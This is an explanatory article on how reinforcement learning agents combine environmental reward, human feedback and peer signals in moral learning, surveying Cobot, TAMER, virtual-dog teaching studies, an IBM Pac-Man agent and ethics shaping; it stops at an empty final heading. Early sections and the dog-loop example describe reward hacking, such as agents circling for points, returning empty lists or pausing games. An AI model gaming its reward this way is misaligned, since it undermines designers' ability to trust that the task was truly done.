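# How learning agents combine human feedback, peer signals and environmental reward in moral learning

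## The three sources of reward and the points at which they meet

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a computer program called an agent learns by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring high rewards. Researchers have used this method to build programs that play games at a superhuman level and to adjust the behaviour of language models. In a smaller body of research, they study whether it can teach an agent to behave acceptably toward people and other agents. There, the rewards often come from several sources at once. The task may reward the agent for finishing quickly, a person may mark it down for the way it finished, and nearby agents may reward or punish it for reasons of their own. When these signals disagree, the agent's conduct depends heavily on how its designers combined them.

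### How an agent learns from reward

At each step the agent observes a state, a description of its situation. For a delivery robot, the state might include its position, its battery charge and the parcel it carries. The agent then takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. Most work assumes that the current state contains everything needed to predict what comes next, a setting called a Markov decision process. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

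A good policy has to look further than the next reward, so the agent tries to maximise the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and γ (gamma) a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, defines the Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), as the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. *Reward Machines* (2020) points out that an agent with the correct Q-values for the best possible policy could act perfectly by always picking the action with the highest Q-value.

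In Q-learning, a common method, the agent starts with guesses at the Q-values and corrects them after every step. Suppose it values an action at 4, takes it, receives a reward of 2 and lands in a state whose best action it values at 5. With γ at 0.9, the new estimate is 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5, and an agent that moves its old estimate a tenth of the way toward the new one raises it to 4.25. The agent must also occasionally try actions that look inferior, or it would never discover that it had undervalued them. In large problems a neural network replaces the table of Q-values. Other methods adjust the policy directly, and developers of language models mostly use these.

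The learning procedure does not record where a reward came from. It adds a point from a game, a frown that a designer has coded as −3 and a fine from another agent into the same sum.

### What each source can and cannot convey

Environmental reward is the number an agent receives from its task, such as game points, a payoff or a passed test. A simulator can easily produce millions of these numbers. They are a reliable record of whether the counted event occurred, but contain no information about anything the designer failed to count. *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) repeats examples from a list that DeepMind researchers compiled. An agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same targets, because the targets gave points and it did not need to finish the race. A sorting program always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted under its evaluation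 metric. Another agent paused its game indefinitely to avoid losing. Earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend is usually called reward hacking.

An environmental reward can accurately measure what an agent earned and still lead to a bad result if it omits how the agent's choice affected others. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 2. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, so agents that learn from their own payoff often learn to defect and end up with 2 each. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but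 all lose if all do so.

Human feedback is what people tell an agent about its conduct through ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations. Its advantage is that people can recognise conduct they cannot define. For example, they can make a language model less toxic by ranking its answers, even though nobody has specified what counts as toxic in every possible sentence. However, people judge only what they see, and they disagree with one another. Tennant and colleagues stress that the choice of raters, including their culture, is likely to shape what the model learns. Few projects can collect a human judgement on every action, so designers commonly train a reward model, a learned function that predicts how people would score an agent's conduct. The agent then maximises the predicted score and can exploit errors in the prediction, which creates another opportunity for reward hacking.

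A peer signal is a reward, punishment, message or visible reaction that reaches an agent from another agent. Peers often bear the consequences of an agent's actions, and their reactions can reveal a local norm (a standard of conduct that a group expects its members to follow) that no designer wrote down. Public sanctions can teach such norms to a newcomer. But peers have interests of their own, and in many experiments they are still learning too. A group can punish a harmless act as consistently as a harmful one, so an agent cannot tell from the punishment alone whether an act is harmful.

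The boundaries between these sources are partly a matter of convention. From one player's side of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player is part of the environment, and that player's defection both lowers the agent's payoff and is a move the agent can see and respond to. Designers also write some rewards in advance to express a moral principle, which Tennant and colleagues call intrinsic rewards. One of their examples gives an agent the sum of both players' payoffs; another penalizes it for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated. These rewards resemble human feedback in that a person wrote them, but they resemble the task score in that no human reacts to what the agent does, so it matters to say who wrote them and when.

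### Conduct that meets a standard

Moral learning here means that training brought an agent's measured conduct into line with a stated standard, either a rule about actions or a description of an acceptable outcome. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe a similar practice in research on normative multi-agent systems, where researchers stipulate a set of norms and count behaviour as moral insofar as it complies. They accept that this gives clear criteria, but think it far from obvious that compliance with a stipulated list matches how philosophers understand morality.

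In one of their examples, a person who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying has responded well to the situation, while a person who gives the same sum because most doctors have brown eyes has not. A record of donations cannot distinguish the two, and most experiments with learning agents likewise record actions without the reasons for them.

Research on language models suggests that good conduct in tested situations is limited evidence of good conduct elsewhere. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, describe a 2022 experiment by Albrecht and colleagues in which models achieved "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets while making basic errors that people rarely make. Rewording a case without changing its moral content could reverse a model's verdict. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found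 that models were highly sensitive even to relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". In their own tests, Kilov and colleagues found that models generally beat non-experts on standard moral vignettes, but several fell below human level when the morally relevant facts were surrounded by irrelevant detail. Conduct in tested situations is still evidence, and most of the experiments can offer nothing stronger.

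An agent rewarded for a certain quantity will tend to score well on it, so Tennant and colleagues recommend measuring things that the reward did not encode. For two-player games they use the total payoff, the lower of the two payoffs, and an equality score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the difference between the payoffs to their sum. A researcher who looked only at the total would miss most of the damage when one player exploits the other. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives a total of 6, a minimum of 3 and an equality score of 1. Under exploitation, the total drops only to 5, but the minimum falls to 1 and the equality score to 0.4.

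### Joining sources in the data, the reward or the policy

Designers can combine sources before any reward exists by pooling ratings or demonstrations from many people in one dataset. They then fit a single reward model to the pooled data, or use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. If people disagreed, the fitting procedure determines how the disagreement is resolved, and the resulting reward function may not record who held which view.

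A more common approach leaves the sources separate until each has produced a number and then adds the numbers up. In a weighted sum,

R = w₁ × task reward + w₂ × human score + w₃ × peer signal

the weights determine how much each source counts. The general name for turning several rewards into one is scalarisation. Weights mean little unless the quantities share a scale. One of the agents that Tennant and colleagues describe combines an equality reward, which runs from 0 to 1, with a bonus for cooperating. Their formula has one parameter to divide the weight between the two and another to bring the bonus onto the equality scale.

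Knoks and Slavkovik have a more basic objection to sums, which is that moral reasons such as promises and harms differ in kind. They expect reasons to be more than numbers that one can always add. Keeping the rewards separate in a list partly addresses this. The agent can then satisfy the highest-ranked objective first and use the next only to choose among the remaining options, a method known as lexicographic ordering. But the ranking is fixed, so it can't accommodate reasons whose priority depends on the circumstances. Saving a drowning child outweighs a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other circumstances a promise might outweigh somebody's welfare.

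A designer can also combine sources after the system has learned a separate policy from each. Rossi and Mattei describe a film recommender for which a parent supplies examples of what a child may and may not watch. The system learns one policy from ratings and another from the parent's examples, and a parameter sets the balance between them, from only the examples to only the ratings. A Pac-Man agent applies the idea to a whole game by switching between a policy for scoring points and one that copies human restraint. A stricter arrangement places a supervisor between the agent and the world to remove forbidden actions before the agent chooses. Combining sources at this stage lets a designer inspect the two policies separately. Training on a weighted sum produces only one policy, which makes it much harder to tell which source led to a given action.

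### A delivery robot and a garden

A small example shows how much depends on how the three rewards are combined. A delivery robot can reach a house by a shortcut through a garden, which earns a task reward of 10, or by the road, which earns 6. A human rates the shortcut −3, and the robot's peers, other delivery robots that use the same path, rate it +1. Neither the human nor the peers rate the road.

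| Route | Task | Human | Peers | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | −3 | +1 | 8 |
| Road | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

With equal weights, the robot goes through the garden. It takes the road only if the human weight w satisfies 10 − 3w + 1 < 6, which gives w > 5/3. If the company doubles its task rewards to 20 and 12, a robot that learned from the task alone still takes the shortcut, as it did before. For the robot with three sources, the condition becomes 20 − 3w + 1 < 12, so w must exceed 3. If the designer had set w at 2, the robot would switch from the road back to the garden, even though nobody's opinion about the flowerbeds had changed.

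That is a conflict of scale, because the human's −3 and the company's 10 were in different units and the equal weights only looked neutral. Less visible choices have similar effects. If the signals of n peers are added together, each worth +1, the human's weight must exceed (4 + n)/3 in the original case, so going from one approving robot to ten raises the threshold from 5/3 to 14/3. Delay raises it too. If the human notices the damage five steps later and γ is 0.9, the −3 shrinks to about −1.8, and with a single peer the weight must exceed about 2.8. Careful rescaling can remove such conflicts.

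Changing the weights cannot help when a source is mistaken. The human may believe that the garden is private when it is a public path with no plants to damage. Giving the human's feedback more weight would then make the robot more likely to act on the error. The designer needs better information, such as a second opinion, a map, or an estimate of how often this person is right. The task reward could also be wrong, if the company's software overstates the time the shortcut saves.

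Finally, suppose that everyone is right about the facts and the numbers share a sensible scale. The company wants quick deliveries, the resident wants an undamaged garden, and the other robots benefit from a well-worn track. The weight now expresses how much each party's interest ought to count, which somebody has to decide because more data will not reveal it. Ranking the human first is also such a decision, and it would keep the robot on the road even if the human's objection were −0.01 and the parcel contained urgent medicine.

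The learner receives the same 10, −3 and +1 in all of these situations. Designers need information from outside the reward to distinguish an error from a difference in units or interests, and a system that merges the sources early tends to discard that information.

### Which combinations researchers have studied

Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) systematically review the field in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*. They searched seven databases, obtained 605 results and kept work published before 4 January 2024. The size of the final set is unclear because their introduction gives 62 papers and their account of the selection gives 48. Attention to the field rose from 2020 and peaked in 2023.

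Most of the papers classified in the review, 22 in all, modify the reward function. Eight modify the policy, a few do both, and only a handful change the value function or the training objective. Fourteen papers use ordinary reinforcement learning, 13 use multi-objective methods, which handle several rewards at once, and 7 use inverse reinforcement learning or a variant. The typical design in the review adds an ethical reward or penalty to a task reward such as profit or efficiency.

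The source of that ethical signal is often unclear. Vishwanath and colleagues identify a designer, user, expert, cooperating human or human–machine team in 14 papers, but report that most of the algorithms come without an explicit statement of who decides right from wrong. Peer signals are even harder to count because the review gives multi-agent learning no category of its own. It notes several uses, but discusses them mainly through problems of sharing resources, where the measure is whether the community can support all its members. The search terms also favoured papers labelled as machine ethics or value alignment, so the review could easily have missed studies of language-model training or of cooperation in games that use other vocabulary.

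The methods are also hard to compare. Few teams used the same test environments, and they generally compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethical component, so the results seldom show whether one way of combining reward sources works better than another. Some of the tests had little to do with ethics, such as one in which a robot chef learned which meals its owner would like.

Without common benchmarks, the most useful way to compare systems is to ask the same four questions of each. Which sources were present? Were they combined in the data, the reward or the policy? What did the agent learn to do, by a stated measure? When the sources conflicted, which prevailed?

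## Human trainers whose praise is added to a task reward

In much of the early work on learning from human praise, people taught programs non-moral tasks, such as making conversation, driving a simulated car up a hill and balancing a pole on a cart. The task closest to enforcing a norm was keeping a virtual dog off the flowerbeds. This work is still relevant to moral learning because some of the experiments compared, on the same task, several points at which a trainer's approval can enter a learning program. Studies of machine ethics have rarely made this comparison.

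### Cobot and its 254 trainers

In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe a program they connected to LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where many users had known one another for years. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held five to twenty people. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions: staying silent, introducing two users, remarking on the mood of the room, raising a topic in one of four ways, or starting a roll call in one of two. A roll call was a local word game in which someone announced a phrase, such as being tired of Monica Lewinsky, and everyone who felt the same joined in. Users trained Cobot by typing "reward" or "punish". It also counted some ordinary gestures, such as a hug or a spanking, as weaker signals.

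Cobot learned only from people's feedback, with no environmental reward, and these people often wanted different things. The designers learned a separate policy for each user rather than pooling the feedback to learn one set of values for the whole community. Cobot then acted on a mixture of the policies of whoever was in the room.

The designers did this for three reasons. Users had different tastes, so it mattered who was present. Learning had to be quick, because people who saw no effect would stop giving feedback. The designers also expected a few enthusiasts to do much of the training, and did not want them to decide how Cobot behaved toward everyone else. For instance, if the mixture were a plain average and a user who wanted only roll calls joined nine users with no preference, the frequency of roll calls would rise from 22% to only 30%.

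Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments, so at most about one action in twenty drew any response. Of the 254 users who took part, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer and 15 gave it 50 times or more. User M gave it 594 times, almost a fifth of the total. For most users the learned policy stayed close to random choice, but for User M it chose roll calls 99% of the time. For User S, who gave feedback 69 times, it chose social commentary 38% of the time, against 11% by chance. Cobot's behaviour shifted sharply toward roll calls when M entered the room and shifted back when M left.

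Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) also report in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* that a few of the policies depended on circumstances. User O seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had already been several. User P followed Cobot to its home, where it was usually alone, and appeared to want different behaviour from it there.

The average reward fell over the five months of the experiment, which is a bad result by the usual test of reinforcement learning. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. LambdaMOO users valued novelty, so a feature that amused them in May could irritate them by August. Satisfied users also stopped commenting. M and S both gave less feedback as the experiment went on, although Cobot had learned what they liked. The researchers therefore compared the rewards these two users had given with the policies learned from them, and found very close agreement.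 This is good evidence that the algorithm learned their preferences, but it doesn't show whether the regulars liked the room any better with Cobot in it.

### TAMER and the trainer's long view

Cobot's algorithm used feedback as an ordinary reward. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that human feedback resembles a Q-value more than a reward, because the trainer has already considered an action's long-term consequences. A chess program typically receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing for the moves in between, so it has to work out which moves mattered. A person watching the game can object to a bad move as soon as it happens.

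Their system, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), builds on this idea. A trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval. The program fits a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how the trainer would rate action a in state s, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Ĥ is a reward model, but TAMER does not add up predicted future praise.

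In earlier work, 19 people trained TAMER agents on mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to climb one of them. The agent loses a point at every step until the car reaches the top. Agents that learned from this task reward improved much more slowly at first than the human-trained agents, but many eventually overtook them.

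Knox and Stone conclude that human feedback is "rich yet flawed" and the task reward "poor yet flawless". People get bored, make mistakes and often have low standards. The task reward is flawless only by definition, because it determines what counts as success, and the same was true of the reward for the boat-racing agent that circled for points.

### Four ways to use the trainer's model

Since the two signals seemed complementary, Knox and Stone tried eight ways of combining them. Their second paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), concentrated on the four that had worked best. In each, β sets the strength of the trainer's influence.

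| Method | Rule | What Ĥ changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) | The reward from which the agent learns |
| Q augmentation | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) | Both the learning and the choice of action |
| Action biasing | Choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), but leave Q itself alone | Only the choice of action |
| Control sharing | With probability β take the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a), otherwise let the agent choose | Only the choice of action |

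The 2010 experiments used mountain car and models from two of the 19 trainers, one about average and the other the best. For comparison, Knox and Stone ran SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, on the task reward alone. Over runs of 500 attempts, action biasing earned the most task reward with both models, and control sharing came second. Reward shaping and Q augmentation also beat SARSA. Of the two worst methods, one gave the agent Ĥ as an extra input and the other offered it the trainer's favourite move as an additional action. Even after 1,000 attempts, SARSA did not reach the final level of most of the successful combinations.

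These gains depended on the agent's initial Q-values, its starting guesses of how good each action is. If they are too high, every action looks worse once the agent has tried it, so steering the agent toward the action the trainer prefers makes that action look worse than untried ones. The combinations almost always did better when the initial Q-values were low.

In 2012 Knox and Stone repeated the comparison and added cart pole, a task that gives a point for every step on which a moving cart keeps a pole upright. On both tasks, action biasing and control sharing beat SARSA alone and TAMER alone in total reward and final performance. Q augmentation also beat both on cart pole, but by a significantly smaller margin. Reward shaping, the method researchers had proposed most often, made no significant difference on cart pole even at the best weight tested.

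A trainer's opinion helps an agent decide what to try, but adding it to the reward corrupts the agent's record of what each action earned. Suppose that action A is worth 10 and action B is worth 8, but the trainer mistakenly rates A at −1 and B at +1, and these ratings are multiplied by a weight, β, of 2. An agent that has tried both actions will choose B under either reward shaping or action biasing. Under reward shaping, it stores a value of 8 for A and 10 for B. Under action biasing, it still stores 10 and 8, and uses the trainer's ratings only when it chooses. If β later falls below 1, the action-biasing agent switches to A immediately, while the reward-shaping agent must try A repeatedly before its stored values recover.

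This account of the mechanism is persuasive, although the evidence comes from two simple control tasks and three trainer models, one of them made by an author. Knox and Stone also let a trainer step in while the agent was learning from the task. They raised the trainer's influence in situations like those that had recently drawn feedback and let it fade elsewhere. Both favoured methods again outperformed SARSA, but three runs per condition were too few for statistical significance.

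### Praise as a comment on the last move

TAMER assumes that trainers are judging the action they have just seen. Ho, Littman and colleagues tested whether people teach this way in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015). They recruited 39 people online to help train 24 virtual dogs to reach a house by following a path and staying out of the garden. Each dog made one move, and the participant responded on a continuous scale that ran from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Together the trials covered every possible move, so the researchers could calculate the total feedback a participant would have given a dog for any route.

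The researchers examined a loop of six moves that took the dog part of the way along the path, through the garden and back to where it began. A teacher who expected dogs to maximise their treats would need to make sure that this loop earned no net reward. For 36 of the 39 participants, the loop earned a positive total, averaging 1.20. Yet when asked, 92% said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises, a pattern like the loop's, to nothing at all.

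The participants fell into two main groups of 17, with five left over. One group praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. The other praised the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house, so a dog could earn praise indefinitely by pacing up and down the path. Only one participant gave feedback that would have suited a reward-maximising dog.

In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight game days. The dog followed a script in which it improved, made no errors on the sixth and seventh days, and then walked the loop on the eighth. The loop still earned the dog a net positive reward from 24 of the 37 people, and the average across the group was 0.67. People gave less praise for correct moves in the later days but did not stop, which suggests that some were trying to wean the dog off praise.

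These dogs could not respond to their teachers, so nobody had seen one exploit the loop. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues) addressed this in later experiments where participants taught live algorithms. Some maximised feedback, and others treated it as a signal about which actions were correct. Across all the experiments, people were strongly biased toward using reward and punishment to communicate.

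### A loop that earns more than the house

A simplified version of the task, with each scolding worth −0.5 and each praise +0.5, shows what can go wrong.

| Move | Feedback | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forward along the path | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2. Forward along the path | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3. Forward along the path | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4. Into the garden | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5. Further through the garden | −0.5 | 0.5 |
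| 6. Out of the garden, back to the start | +0.5 | 1.0 |

Each response makes sense as a comment on the move, including the praise for leaving the garden. But a dog that completes the loop is back where it started with a net reward of 1 and can go round again, which makes the loop a positive reward cycle. Suppose the direct route to the house takes six moves, five of them praised and the last rewarded with treats worth +1. That route earns 3.5 in total and ends the lesson. A dog that values later rewards as much as immediate ones can earn more by circling first, because each loop adds another 1.

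Steep enough discounting can prevent this. With γ at 0.9, the direct route is worth about 2.6 and endless circling about 2.0, so the dog goes inside. With γ at 0.99, the direct route is worth 3.4 and circling 17.0, so the dog never goes inside. Adding an environmental reward of 10 for entering the house raises the value of the direct route only to 12.9. The reward would have to exceed about 14.3 to make going inside the better choice.

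The teacher could remove the cycle by rewarding only entry to the house, or by punishing backward moves heavily enough to cancel the profit. Designers also have a mathematical remedy, which is to give each state a score φ and pay the agent only for changes in it:

extra reward = φ(s′) − φ(s)

Here s is the old state and s′ is the new one. The changes cancel over any complete loop, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles. One of the eight methods in the 2010 comparison worked this way, with φ(s) set to the highest rating the model predicted for any action in s. It had the least influence of the eight. Knox and Stone suggest that trainers' feedback mostly concerns which action is better in a given state and contains little information about which states are better, so a score for each state loses most of what the trainer knew.

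Another solution is to build a learner that does not collect praise at all. The signal-reading learner that Ho and colleagues describe starts with several hypotheses about what the teacher wants, and it revises them after each response using Bayes' rule:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(feedback | history, π*) × P(π*)

The symbol π* stands for the teacher's target policy. Suppose the learner thinks the target is equally likely to be following the path or crossing the garden, and assumes that the teacher praises a correct move 90% of the time and an incorrect one 10% of the time. After the teacher praises it once for following the path, the probability that the path is the target rises from 50% to 90%. After a second time, it is about 99%. Further praise barely changes the learner's beliefs, so the learner has no reason to go round again. The same calculation can allow for teachers who are often mistaken.

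Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) built two algorithms that interpret feedback as communication and take the trainer's teaching strategy into account. They can therefore learn from silence, which suggests that an action was right if the trainer normally punishes errors. Such an algorithm might have coped better with Cobot's Users M and S, whose feedback declined once they had what they wanted.

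People appear to expect punishment to work as a message too. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates disapproval to be as effective as a harmful one. If so, an engineer who enters a user's frown as −3 records how strongly the user disapproved but omits most of what the frown meant. The user ratings that OpenAI later used as a reward in training ChatGPT may omit meaning in the same way.

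### When the trainer should overrule the task

The advantage of action biasing is the hardest of these results to apply to moral learning. In both comparisons, Knox and Stone measured success by task reward alone. The trainer's role was to help the agent earn more of that reward, and they faded the trainer's influence so that the task reward would eventually determine the agent's behavior. This is sensible when the task reward is right and the trainer may be wrong. But a trainer who objects on moral grounds is often pointing to something the task reward leaves out.

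In the earlier example with one approving peer, the delivery robot kept to the road only while the weight on the human's objection was above 5/3. Suppose that weight starts at 3 and shrinks by 2% after each delivery, the rate Knox and Stone used after each attempt in 2010. It drops below 5/3 after the thirtieth delivery, and the robot goes back through the garden even though the resident objects as much as on the first day.

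Letting influence fade whenever feedback stops has a similar effect. Cobot's most dedicated trainers went quiet when they were satisfied, and a resident who sees the robot using the road for a month has no reason to keep complaining. The robot's designer could hold the weight constant, but that would also make any mistakes in the resident's feedback permanent. Approval and disapproval also carry too little information to show the robot what the resident wants. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, distinguish evaluative feedback, which rates an action, from corrective feedback, which also indicates the right one. A −3 alone could mean that the robot should take the road, or that it should go through the garden more carefully.

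## Game-playing agents restrained by human examples

The robot can learn more from a resident walking the delivery route by road than from a rating of −3, because the walk includes the right action. Researchers have used such examples to restrain agents that play games for points. Games are convenient for this because the score is an exact environmental reward and researchers can count every forbidden act.

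*Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) describes in detail the Pac-Man agent mentioned earlier, which IBM researchers designed to switch between a points-seeking policy and a restrained one.

### A rule recovered from 100 games

In Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze eating dots while ghosts chase it. In IBM's version, each of the 97 dots earned 10 points and clearing the maze earned 500. Colliding with a ghost subtracted 500 points and ended the game, and every step subtracted 1. The maze also held two capsules, and for 40 frames after eating one, Pac-Man could eat the ghosts for 200 points each.

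The researchers chose "don't eat ghosts" as the rule for the agent to learn. As with many norms, an agent can earn more by breaking this rule, though eating a Pac-Man ghost isn't immoral. The researchers calculated that an agent could score at most 2,170 points in a game, or 1,370 without eating ghosts.

The agent learned its first policy from the score alone, by Q-learning. This policy averaged 1,675.86 points over 100 games, with a best score of 2,144. The second policy came from 100 demonstrations of play that avoided eating ghosts. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm inferred a reward from them, on the assumption that it was a weighted sum of four quantities: dots eaten, games won, ghosts eaten and games lost. The researchers then rescaled the result to about the same overall size as the game's own rewards, which gives roughly these values:

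| Event | Points in the game | Reward inferred from the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +2.7 |
| Clearing the maze | +500 | +53 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | −930 |
| Losing the game | −500 | −225 |

The algorithm inferred a large penalty for eating ghosts without being given the rule. A policy trained on the inferred rewards averaged 1,268.52 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game, or about one every 33 games.

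The researchers generated the demonstration games with another program instead of human players. They had trained it on the game's score, with a penalty of 1,000 for each ghost eaten. To imitate human error, they made it choose a random move 3% of the time. They acknowledge that a real application would need human demonstrators, since a designer who could train such a program would already know the rule.

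The synthetic games made the problem easier. The demonstrator played well and followed one rule consistently. Its errors were random, whereas human teachers can depart systematically from what a learner expects, as people did when they praised virtual dogs for pacing along the path. The algorithm could also attach rewards to only four quantities, one of which was ghosts eaten, so it did not have to work out what kind of thing the demonstrator was avoiding. The result is good evidence that the method can recover a simple rule from competent play, but much weaker evidence that it could extract a norm from real people's games.

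### The tipping point in λ

To combine the two policies, Noothigattu and colleagues used a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among a few options after observing the situation, and learns from the reward that follows. Here the options were the two policies. The bandit observed only the distance to the nearest edible ghost, along with a constant. After each move it received the reward

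r = λ[r_C + γV_C(s′)] + (1 − λ)[r_R + γV_R(s′)]

In this formula, r_R is the number of points the move earned and r_C is the reward inferred from the demonstrations for the same move. V_R(s′) and V_C(s′) are the returns expected from the new state under the points-seeking and restrained policies, which let the bandit account for later consequences. The weight λ (lambda) runs from 0, where the bandit always uses the points-seeking policy, to 1, where it always uses the restrained one.

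The researchers trained the bandit for 100 games at each value of λ and tested it on 100 more. The agent ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or below and almost none when it was above 0.22.

A rough calculation explains why the change was so abrupt. Eating a ghost contributes 200(1 − λ) to the bandit's reward through the score and −930λ through the inferred penalty. The two cancel when λ is 200/1,130, or about 0.18. The measured threshold is a little higher, which is unsurprising because this estimate ignores the V terms. Since every ghost brings the same points and the same penalty, eating them is worthwhile either every time or never. If a ghost were worth 400 points and the penalty stayed the same, the estimated threshold would rise to 0.30, and a λ of 0.25 that had restrained the agent might no longer do so.

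With moderate values of λ above the threshold, the bandit learned to use the points-seeking policy until Pac-Man ate a capsule, switch to the restrained policy while ghosts were edible, and switch back when the effect wore off. This routine, which nobody had programmed, is sensible because the agent can't break the rule when no ghost is edible, so it loses nothing by pursuing points then.

The researchers combined the sources at the policy stage so that an observer could see which policy is in control at every step. They explain how a similar weight could instead combine the two sets of demonstrations or the two rewards, but they report no test of either. Switching could not have added much to the score in this game, because the restrained policy alone averaged 1,268.52 of the 1,370 points possible without eating ghosts. It would matter more where demonstrators know the rule but are poor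 at the task.

The agent learned from the demonstrations that eating ghosts was bad, but whether it acted on this depended on λ, which the user chooses. With the same 100 games as demonstrations, the agent behaved in opposite ways at λ = 0.21 and λ = 0.23. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that future work might learn λ from demonstrations as well.

In *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) let the designer set a similar weight in a film recommender of the kind described earlier. The system receives no feedback about the constraints after the teaching phase, so a teacher's silence does not weaken them, whereas it would have under the fading influence that Knox and Stone used. However, the teacher also cannot correct a constraint that the system has misunderstood.

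Two of the Pac-Man researchers later worked on replacing the bandit with a psychological model. In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) first infer from demonstrations how large a penalty each violation carries, so that the agent can treat some as worse than others. The agent then considers one thing at a time, chosen at random with fixed probabilities, and adds up its preferences, so it can decide differently in the same situation. A small change in the probabilities alters how often it breaks a rule, whereas a small change in λ could turn an agent that always complied into one that never did.

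Glazier and colleagues report strong performance on route length, violations and total reward. But they wanted to reproduce the trade-offs people make, including irrational ones. Reproducing these trade-offs is useful for predicting when a driver will break the speed limit in an emergency, but less useful for a norm that the agent should never break.

### Ethics shaping from ordinary behaviour

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed altering an agent's reward using records of everyday human behaviour, which are plentiful even when people who can demonstrate a task well are hard to find. They assumed that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever goal the person is pursuing. For example, a designer could reward a robot for shopping and let it learn from passers-by to help a lost child.

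The method estimates from the data how likely a person would be to take each action in each state, and compares this with the agent's own policy. It adds an extra reward H to the task reward:

- H = −c_n × D if the agent is more likely than people to take the action, and people almost never take it
- H = +c_p × D if the agent is less likely than people to take the action, and people nearly always take it
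- H = 0 otherwise

The designer sets the thresholds for "almost never" and "nearly always", as well as c_n and c_p, which determine the strength of the penalties and bonuses. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are identical.

If 2% of people cut through the garden and the delivery robot does so 90% of the time, D is about 3.2. Once the robot reduces its rate to 10%, D is only about 0.08 and the penalty has almost disappeared. If the company still rewards the shortcut more, the robot may start using it more often until the penalty grows again, so the method could settle on occasional violations instead of eliminating them.

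Wu and Lin tested the method on three tasks, again with synthetic human data. In the first, a robot crossed a room of 10 by 10 squares to fetch milk. The room held 16 babies, five of them crying. The task reward was 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for every other step, so a robot trained on it alone had no reason to avoid walking over a baby. The simulated people wandered at random but avoided quiet babies and comforted crying ones next to them, each with a probability of 0.95. With ethics shaping, the robot walked over fewer quiet babies, comforted more crying ones and took about as long to learn the task. It also comforted more babies than the simulated people did, because it learned to plan a route past several crying babies, while the people reacted only to babies next to them.

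The other two tasks involved driving. In one, the agent had to avoid other cars and injured cats, but its task reward did not depend on the cats. Ethics shaping greatly reduced the number of cats it hit and made no significant difference to collisions with other cars or to task reward. In the other, the agent could rescue elderly people with dementia who were trapped in traffic. With shaping, it rescued many more of them but earned a slightly lower task reward.

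The method treats whatever most people in the data do as ethical, and the cat experiment shows why this is a weakness. When a driver had to choose between hitting a cat and hitting a car, the simulated people put avoiding the cat first. Few motorists would accept this priority, since cars have people in them. Wu and Lin argue that collecting data from people with many different goals removes unethical biases, because only universal norms should appear throughout, but shared bad habits would appear throughout too. If most drivers speed, the method will not penalise speeding and may reward it. It can also penalise a harmless action simply because people rarely take it.

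### Computing a weight that guarantees compliance

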